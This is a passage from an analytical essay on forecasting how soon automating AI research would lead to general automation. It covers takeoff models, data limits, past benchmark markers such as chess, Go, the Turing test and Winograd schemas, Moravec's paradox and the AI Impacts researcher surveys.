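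If chips do become the constraint, automating other jobs would help to automate AI research, which partly reverses the causal order. Making many more chips requires factories, equipment and energy, so AI would have to take over work throughout the chip industry and its suppliers before AI research could speed up much further.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Even if automated researchers make rapid progress, Reed doubts that it would extend far beyond AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improves itself against tests inside a data centre would keep scoring higher, but it might only be learning to do well on the tests.

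Reed first observes that models become good at the tasks they are trained on. Much of their recent progress comes from purpose-built training exercises. Mechanize, a company that makes them, says one engineer may spend a week on an exercise that corrects a single failure. If training on a few subjects gave models general ability, AI companies would hardly need to buy so many exercises.

For most jobs, the material for such practice does not exist. There is plenty of text about negotiating or running a company, but there are few records of each step someone took and the result. Training a model on this text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. Anthropic's model Claude can write convincing advice about the game but does not play it very well.

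The usual answer is that better methods will learn more from each example. Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no examples, since a method that needs only a thousandth of the data still needs some.

Simulated practice has problems too, because the automated researchers would have to judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. Automatic graders make mistakes even in programming. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The finding also weakens Clark's evidence, because a score of 93.9% overstates how much of the work is good enough to use.

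Some information does not exist until people act. No simulation can reveal what customers will pay for a new product before they have had to choose. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the economy, slowly and at considerable cost.

### Forethought's replies on data

Four months after Reed's essay, Forethought examined whether a lack of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing many more chips. It considered most of the same objections.

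With today's methods, AI would need millions of examples to learn each job, but Forethought expects the automated researchers to invent methods that need no more examples than a person does. The essay distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains can likewise learn string theory, though they evolved for a life of hunting.

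**A learning method developed in a data centre may not work outside it.** Reed asks how the researchers could compare two learning methods without real problems to test them on. Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems, and on a few real-world tasks. Success would be good evidence that the method learns quickly. But a computer can score most digital tasks soon after the attempt, so the test is weaker evidence about jobs in which a decision's results take years to appear.

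One objection is that training data cannot keep growing exponentially. Forethought answers that it does not have to, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. The essay concedes that computing power could still be a limit, because some software improvements work only when models also get larger. This could plausibly prevent an explosion altogether.

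**People cannot supply examples that are better than human work.** Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which is harder. Models can also use today's techniques partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When an AI invents a new technique, nobody has written about it yet, so the AI may be worse at using it than at using older methods. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

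Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, but thinks progress would still accelerate. Suppose that three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and that the lack of data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, each still half as long as the one before. This depends on the proportional slowdown staying the same. If the lack of data didn't affect the first step but doubled the time for the second and quadrupled it for the third, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant slowdown, and would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

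**The data for other jobs is missing.** Forethought agrees with Reed that AI would still have to learn from the real world after the explosion, but expects this to be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months of recording would provide more than 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share what sets them apart from competitors, but AI developers could pay them very well or train a model for one company's exclusive use. Once one firm in a competitive industry had accepted, the others would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

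Reed and Forethought therefore disagree mainly about how much AI can learn from recordings of other people's work. Recordings of 300 years of bookkeeping would contain almost every situation that comes up, along with the correct response. Recordings of four months of starting companies would contain thousands of decisions but very few outcomes. Forethought's estimate looks much more plausible for work like bookkeeping than for work like starting companies.

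Forethought is less confident about the first step, automating AI research itself. Few records show how good researchers choose what to investigate, and this lack of data might significantly delay that step.

### Work that needs a body

A thousand nurses with cameras on their heads would produce a lot of data about nursing, but a machine would still need hands to do the work. Better software can improve robot control and help engineers design new robots, but it cannot by itself produce a hand strong, sensitive and durable enough to lift a patient. Engineers would have to build and test many versions, and these tests take time.

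This adds more to the delay in forecasts of adoption than in forecasts of feasibility. A small number of working robots would be enough to show that a machine can do a nurse's job, but replacing nurses would take millions of robots and factories to build them.

Many forecasts leave out physical work. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of a study published in 2023, counts only cognitive tasks, which include anything that the brain does or that people could do remotely. This covers a plumber's judgement about which pipe to replace but not the physical work of replacing it, so AI could reach 100% on this measure even if no machine could fix a sink.

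### Turning the order into a number

Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, and counts AI as able to automate a task if it can "readily" do it, meaning that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take less than a year.

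Davidson measures the distance between the two points in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets as much from one calculation as an old method got from ten, each calculation counts as ten. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent.

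The gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate 100% of tasks to that needed for 20%. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, though anything from 10 to 100 million seemed possible.

The evidence for this figure is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would be a 90,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people suggested only one or two orders of magnitude.

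The delay is the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Suppose that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Then

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 a year = 8 years.

For a gap of two orders of magnitude, the same division gives four years. Davidson's figure is two to three years, because growth is faster early on, when developers can still raise the share of the world's AI chips they use for a single training run.

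This calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research. In Davidson's full model, AI that does a share *x* of research tasks makes research faster by a factor of between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³, depending on how much the remaining human tasks slow it down. The factor is at most about 2 at 20% of tasks, between 2 and 8 at 50%, and between 4 and 64 at 75%. AI therefore speeds up its own development well before it can do all of the research. With Davidson's best guesses and a more careful treatment of human investment, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it.

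The order in which jobs become automatable affects the result. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so that AI might do 40% of research tasks when it could do 20% of all tasks. Across 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, the median time to cross the gap was about three years, with a tenth of simulations taking less than ten months and a tenth more than 12 years.

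Davidson's gap begins when machines can do 20% of all tasks, whereas the delay *d* in the causal form begins when they can do all of AI research. The same method still works for *d*. If general automation requires ten times as much effective compute as automated AI research, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, *d* is two years. If automated researchers increase that growth to three orders of magnitude a year, *d* falls to four months. Davidson's model does not include data, so either figure could be too low.

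### What later models changed

Both computing power and software improved faster after 2023 than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's settings originally gave a date of 2040 for general AI, and that updating the model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives a date of 2034.

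Davidson started from estimates that compare AI training with the human brain, while the AI Futures Project instead extrapolates METR's time horizons. It also divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In its model, AI first takes over all the coding, then matches the best human researchers in taste, and finally matches top experts in virtually all cognitive work. Faster coding helps less and less because the computing power available for experiments limits how much code is worth writing.

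With the project's median settings, improvements in research taste alone would not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results for what the model omits and gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding.

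Modellers have put most of their effort into predicting when AI research will be automated, and how long other jobs would take to follow remains the least developed part of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough", and it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts only the automation of AI research. It also criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on time horizons. Changing one assumption about how these grow moves the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

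### What the delay depends on

If AI research is among the first jobs to be automated, that may lead to general automation, but it would not mean that general automation has already happened. When a model first trains its successor without help, machines might still be unable to do most other jobs. People would then have reason to expect those jobs to be automated too, but would still have to estimate when.

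A rough estimate has two parts. The first is the time that research needs to produce sufficiently capable models, which is the remaining gap, *G*, divided by the growth rate, *g*. The second is the time, *w*, that AI then needs to gather data from the world and that engineers need to build suitable robots:

*d* ≈ *G*/*g* + *w*.

The table uses invented gaps and growth rates, and sets *w* at one year, which is Forethought's guess for most work in competitive industries.

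| Remaining gap | Growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Growth of 3 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 3 years | 1 year 4 months |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 7 years | 2 years |

Computing power matters mainly through *g*, because a shortage of chips for experiments would keep growth low however many automated researchers there were. *G* depends on how far progress in research carries over to other work. If Reed is right that it hardly carries over, more effective compute would not close the gap, and most of the delay would be in *w*.

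When research is fast, *w* makes up most of the total time, as in the top right cell, where it accounts for 12 of the 16 months. It is short for jobs where recordings contain most of what a worker needs to know, and long for jobs that need new robots or where success takes years to measure. Companies could shorten it by developing robots and recording workers before AI research is fully automated, though workers could refuse to wear the cameras, which would lengthen it.

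## Past claims that a task would need general intelligence

We can't yet check the causal form against a finished case, because nobody has fully automated AI research. The completeness form has a longer record. Since the 1950s, people have named several tasks they thought only a generally intelligent machine could do, and machines have since done some of them. For each of those tasks, we can look at what kind of machine did it and what else that machine could do.

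### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many possible continuations for a machine to examine them all, so they expected a strong program to pick out the few that matter, as a strong player does, and this selection looked like thinking.

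Their sentence is hedged, and it concerns only what the builders would have understood. Douglas Hofstadter made a stronger claim, about the programs themselves, in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter predicted that any programs able to beat anyone at chess would "not be exclusively chess players" but "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Such a program might decline a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", to step back from an activity and consider it from outside, and that a program with this ability would not stay confined to chess.

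In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It chose its moves by searching possible sequences of moves and evaluating the resulting positions, and it could not discuss poetry or any other subject.

A chess program searches by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. A formula then scores the position at the end of each line. IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue's formula with help from grandmasters, and it included factors such as the pieces on the board and the king's safety. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −5, and move B allows two that lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −5 and B with the one that leads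 to 0, so the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can use a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning and drop A as soon as it finds the −5, without looking at the other reply.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means scoring 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue could score about 200 million a second, according to The New York Review of Books, so this would take about nine seconds. With ideal pruning, it would need to score only about 86,000 positions.

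Search also makes up for a crude formula. If a plan loses a rook three moves later, the program reaches a position without the rook, and a formula that only counts pieces is enough to reject the plan. A human player needs judgement to foresee the danger. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that no machine could examine everything, but a machine that examined a few billion positions with a rough formula did not need a player's judgement. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted that chess programs rely on the game's limited branching.

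Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov but lost the match. Simon had expected computers to catch up with people through selectivity and had not understood that brute force would get them there, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, published just after the match. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless moves, while the philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator.

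What else Deep Blue could do matters more to a forecaster than whether it was thinking. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing before the second match, pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* how little that was. The program could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, though a child who has just learned the rules can answer both questions. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the first match by stepping back to work out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the second match in 1997, so that example no longer held. Abstraction may still be what makes people adaptable, but a machine could become the best chess player in the world without it.

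Hofstadter gave up the claim in 1996, more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. "I used to think chess required thought," he said, adding that a program can bypass deep thinking in chess just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. He put music and literature above chess because they "require a soul". The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord chose writing fiction as the true test, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or filling in a tax form without being audited.

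### Go

By 1997, Go was already the usual example of a task thought to need general intelligence. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. The New York Times wrote that year that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper that such a victory might take a hundred years or longer, a remark Smithsonian Magazine later recalled.

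The method used for chess did not work for Go. A Go position has roughly 250 legal moves. At Deep Blue's speed, an unpruned six-move search would take nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go. Evaluating positions was an even greater obstacle. All stones are alike, and a group that looks safe may be lost fifty moves later, so nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said a program would have to play smart, like a person.

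The first sign that Go would not need general intelligence came in August 2009, when a program called Fuego played a top professional, Chou Chun-hsun, on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Fuego's developers, reports that the program was playing at a grandmaster's level although it knew only the basic rules. Nobody could write a formula for judging Go positions, so programs of this type play many partly random games from a position to the end and count how many each side wins.

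AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, added learned judgement. Its developers first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players to predict the moves such players would make. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. The developers used positions from these games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During play, AlphaGo used the first network to narrow the search to a few promising moves, then evaluated them using the second network and quick simulated games. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

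In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Le Roux (2016) reported in *Game over?* that experts had thought such a result was about a decade away. In March, nineteen years after Hut's hundred-year estimate, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

Fotland was half right. Brute force alone did fail at Go, and AlphaGo succeeded through something like the selectivity that Simon had once expected in chess, but its judgement applied only to Go. Go was still a better sign than chess of what was coming, though this was not visible in what AlphaGo itself could do. Deep Blue's formula and special chips were of little use outside chess, while AlphaGo's approach led to AlphaZero, which Forethought uses as an example of a learning method that is more general than any one network it trains.

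### The Turing test

The best-known example is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He noted that questions and answers can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". This is the main reason for believing that only general intelligence could pass, though Turing did not write that himself. Yampolskiy's argument that the test is AI-complete also relies on this breadth of subjects.

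Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. People later turned this prediction into a pass mark, which made the test much easier. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30% of judges, according to Commonsense Reasoning. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance. Hardly anyone in the field took the result as a sign of general intelligence.

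Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter version of the Turing test in 2025, in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time. The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that after five minutes, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, the figure fell to 36%. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with a persona reached 59% in a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations.

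In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and found that only one participant mistook a version of GPT-4 for a person. They call claims of a pass premature. Their result shows that the format matters, but GPT-4 was also the older model.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, made the test harder in another way. They ran it in Finnish, set no time limit, and had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions for passing as human. They expected Finnish judges to identify the model. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human writer. They did better when they asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

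The Finnish test had only 36 games, too few to rule out that judges can tell the difference about two-thirds of the time. Judges with special knowledge may do better. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Yampolskiy's proof concerns a machine that could pass every possible Turing test, and no experiment has come close to that.

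GPT-4o, which Jones and Bergen ran without a persona, won 21% of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, won 23%. The test did not separate them, even though GPT-4o could write software and summarise legal documents and ELIZA could do neither. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and models did win partly by making typing errors and not knowing things.

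### Winograd schemas

Dissatisfaction with the Turing test had already led Hector Levesque to propose a rival test in 2010, based on Winograd schemas. Davis, who had described how little Deep Blue knew, helped to develop it. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "big". The reader has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

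In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern stated explicitly that "doing better than guessing requires subjects to figure out what is going on". They preferred a choice between two answers to the Turing test, which rewards deception and lets a program dodge questions. They also foresaw that a programmer might find a trick, and designed the pairs of sentences to prevent it. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical but have different answers, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly one of them right. They excluded pairs that a program could solve from word associations, such as one about a racing car and a school bus in which one of them is "going so fast". They thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistics about the word that changes to decide when to switch its answer.

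Early results on the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to support this claim. Nobody won a prize in a 2016 contest, where the best program scored 58% and guessing would have scored about 50%, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Three years later the test was nearly solved. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on the standard set of 273 problems.

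The programs that did this began with a language model trained to fill in missing words across a huge amount of text. Researchers then trained it further on pronoun problems. Kocijan's version hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "the trophy" and "the suitcase" in the gap. The statistics Levesque and colleagues had considered were counts of which words occur together. A large network can learn much subtler regularities, including many that reflect how objects and people behave.

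Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who reported the 90.1% score, doubted that it showed common sense. They suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, so for *WinoGrande* they built a set of 44,000 new problems, filtered to remove such patterns. The best models scored 79% on it, against 94% for people. Part of the earlier success was therefore an artefact of the test, though 79% is still well above guessing.

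In a February 2011 email, Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, expected a smart graduate student to solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program that did much better than chance. Kocijan and his colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, conclude that the critics were right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

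That seems correct about the test, but Hofstadter also expected the winning technique to be a narrow trick, and it was not. The same approach, with larger models and more text, led to the general-purpose systems that passed the Turing test a few years later. In 2023 remarks reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

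### How much better the claim did for language

The table compares the systems that first did each task.

| Marker | System | Built for the marker? | What else the system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Deep Blue | Yes, including its chips | Nothing |
| Go, 2016 | AlphaGo | Yes, by a more general method | Nothing |
| Winograd schemas, 2019 | Language models with extra training on pronouns | Partly | Other short language tasks, with extra training for each |
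| Turing test, 2025 | GPT-4.5 with a persona | No | Much work with text and code, without extra training |

The completeness form was wrong for chess and Go. A weaker version has held up so far for the Turing test, namely that a machine needs broad ability in language to pass a demanding test of open conversation. ELIZA and its descendants fooled some people for decades, but did poorly once interrogators could compare them directly with a person. So someone who predicted in 1990 that the first machine to pass would also be useful for many other things was right.

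The strong version of the claim was that such a machine could do every other job or would soon learn to. The first part was wrong, since GPT-4.5 could not run a company or fix a sink when it passed. A year later, by the figures Clark cites, the best models had only an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. Whether the rest will follow "soon" is still an open question for language, but not for chess, because almost thirty years have passed since Deep Blue's victory.

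The test was also a poor guide to timing. GPT-4.5 passed with a persona and failed without one, though it had the same knowledge both times. GPT-4o failed even though it was already useful for much work. A forecaster who waited for a pass would have learned late that machines had become broadly capable with language.

### Moravec's paradox

In all four cases, people guessed wrong about which parts of a task are hard for a machine. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec proposed that such errors follow a pattern. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

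Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation, which also lay behind his landscape of abilities. Animals have been under pressure to see, move and avoid danger for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to handle these tasks. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older machinery supports it. On this view, it is harder to build a machine that matches human vision than one that beats people at chess, because evolution has had far less time to refine the reasoning that chess requires.

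A second reason, independent of evolutionary age, is that people can often state the rules they follow when they reason but cannot say how they recognise a face. In 1988 most AI programmers worked by writing down rules, so they could not reproduce skills that nobody could put into words.

As an explanation of why chess came before household robots, this is convincing. As a rule for forecasting, it has several weaknesses.

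Nobody has established how often it holds. Tasks fall into four groups, and the paradox concerns only two of them.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling day from night | Clearing a dinner table |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Predicting next year's share prices |

People write about tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, or the reverse, because these are surprising. Researchers spend little time on tasks that are easy for both because the problems are trivial, and they rarely compare people with machines on tasks that are hard for both because both fail. Showing that difficulty for people predicts ease for machines, or even that the two are unrelated, would require a fair sample of all four kinds of task, and it is hard to say what a fair sample would be.

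The evolutionary explanation also makes some wrong predictions about order. Vision is far older than mathematics, but by 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a trained person at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, when no machine could do research mathematics. Winograd schemas pose a different problem, because people solve them as effortlessly as they see or walk, but language is recent by evolutionary standards. If the explanation can rely on age for vision and effortlessness for language, it can fit almost any result.

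The obstacles have changed too. Once machines could learn from examples, people no longer had to state the rules of a skill, and the supply of data and the difficulty of running trials became more important. The internet holds billions of photographs and sentences but very few records of what fingers feel as they lift a glass. Like the paradox, this explanation predicts that robots will lag behind chatbots, but it also explains why recognising photographs became easy. If someone records enough people handling glasses, the task could quickly become easier for robots. Moravec also thought the difficulty was temporary, and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

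### Tasks expected to fall early

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of expecting machines to master a task soon because they could already do part of it. For example, Simon's ten-year forecast for chess came true thirty years late. According to Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, many scientists in the 1950s chose chess as an area where computers could make rapid progress.

Predictions about self-driving cars were first too pessimistic and then too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could not do. They wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce a driver's behaviour. The following year, five driverless vehicles completed a desert course of about 130 miles, and by 2010 Google was testing cars on public roads. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey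 Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could use such cars. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and then had to expand one city at a time.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules, but engineers got around this with machine learning, detailed maps and better sensors. Brin and Musk underestimated how much work remains after a good demonstration. Most of that work is handling situations that a given car meets once in many thousands of miles. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so a thousand perfect miles is very little evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver.

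Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists had a similar fault. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Networks were improving fast at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of image, and he extrapolated from this to the whole occupation. The forecast was early even for reading images, since certified radiologists still led in the 2025 RadLE results.

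These errors are not evidence against the completeness form, because neither Brin nor Hinton thought the job needed general intelligence. But they do limit what one can conclude from chess and Go. A forecaster who concluded from those games that narrow methods can do every supposedly deep task would have agreed with Hinton. In driving and radiology, narrow methods handled the common cases early but left many rarer ones unsolved.

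### Which claims people remember

Nobody has a full list of claims that a task would need general intelligence. The well-known ones are remembered largely because they failed, and Hofstadter's dialogue about poetry makes a better story than a cautious prediction that turned out right.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people had made 50 such claims whose outcomes we now know, and 20 were wrong. If later writers retell 16 of the 20 wrong claims but only 4 of the 30 right ones, 80% of the 20 claims a reader sees will be wrong, compared with 40% of all 50.

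Timing adds another bias. We can settle a claim that a task needs general intelligence only after a machine has done the task, and machines tend to do tasks with narrow solutions first. No broadly capable systems existed before about 2020, so any task a machine did before then was done by a narrow system. Claims about tasks that do need general intelligence would still be unsettled. Even a complete list of settled claims would therefore make the completeness form look worse than it is.

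Deep Blue refuted the claim that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, however many claims about other tasks were right. But the famous failures are a biased sample, so they don't show how likely the next claim that a task needs general intelligence is to fail. Estimating that requires writing down the tasks, the standard for success and the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, as one survey of AI researchers did in 2016.

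## What AI researchers expected to be automated last

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran that survey in May and June 2016. It wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) responded. It repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents (a 17% response rate), and in October 2023 with 2,778 from five conferences and a journal (15%). Most of the questions stayed the same, so the answers can be compared over time.

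Grace and colleagues, who led the surveys, asked about general automation in two ways. Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The rest estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

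AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, shows that people in the occupation group first gave dates by which the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become fully automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave a date for it. After that, they gave a date for all occupations.

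### AI researchers came late, but not last

The table shows median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a 50% chance, and the other half estimated the chance within a fixed number of years. The first column of figures therefore comes from different people than the other two.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
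|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| Late occupation of the respondent's choice | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Of the four listed jobs, respondents expected AI researcher to be automated last, 20 years later than the next. But their median estimate for a job they chose themselves was 50 years later still, so they did not generally expect AI research to be the last job automated.

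They also didn't expect other jobs to be automated soon after AI research. The median forecast for automating all occupations is 40 years later than the median for automating the job of AI researcher. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believed, but 40 years is much longer than the short delay the causal form requires.

Answers to another question fit poorly with such a long delay. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 53% of those asked in 2023 rated it at least that likely. The more likely explanation seems to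 be that many respondents never compared their answers to the two questions, although someone who accepts the argument might still expect a few jobs to last for decades, perhaps because robots are hard to build.

The table also contains a plainer contradiction. The median date for all occupations to become automatable is ten years earlier than the median for the late occupation, even though all occupations include that one. This could not happen if every respondent had dated all occupations no earlier than the job they chose. Unless the difference comes from people who skipped one of the questions, some respondents must have contradicted themselves within about a minute.

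The order had barely changed by 2023. Grace and colleagues chart the expected automation dates for four occupations, with retail salespeople first, then truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers. Compared with respondents in 2016, those in 2022 and 2023 gave earlier dates for AI researchers and later dates for the other three jobs.

Between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, forecasts changed most for the jobs expected to be automated last. Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers, among respondents who gave years rather than probabilities. The estimate for AI researchers fell by about 22 years (confidence interval 9 to 35), while the estimate for surgeons fell by six years and the one for truck drivers hardly changed. Respondents also skipped the question about AI researchers more often than the question about any other job, although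 90% of those who saw it answered.

### Which jobs people named

For 2023, Grace and colleagues sorted the late occupations that people named into the categories of O\*NET, an American database of occupations. These were the five most common:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
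| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The paper gives no counts for individual job titles, so it does not show how many of the 91 meant AI research rather than, say, pure mathematics.

AI researchers named jobs like their own more often than any other kind. They may be right, since they know what the work involves. But people in any profession see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other jobs, and these respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have brought that job to mind. Asking surgeons or electricians the same question would help show whether people tend to name their own profession.

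The answers also give little support to the idea that a single job is the obvious marker. Computer and mathematical jobs make up only 29% of the answers in the top five categories, and substantial numbers of respondents named scientists, doctors, managers and artists. Manual trades are not in the top five, though one would expect them there based on Moravec's paradox.

### Every task before every job

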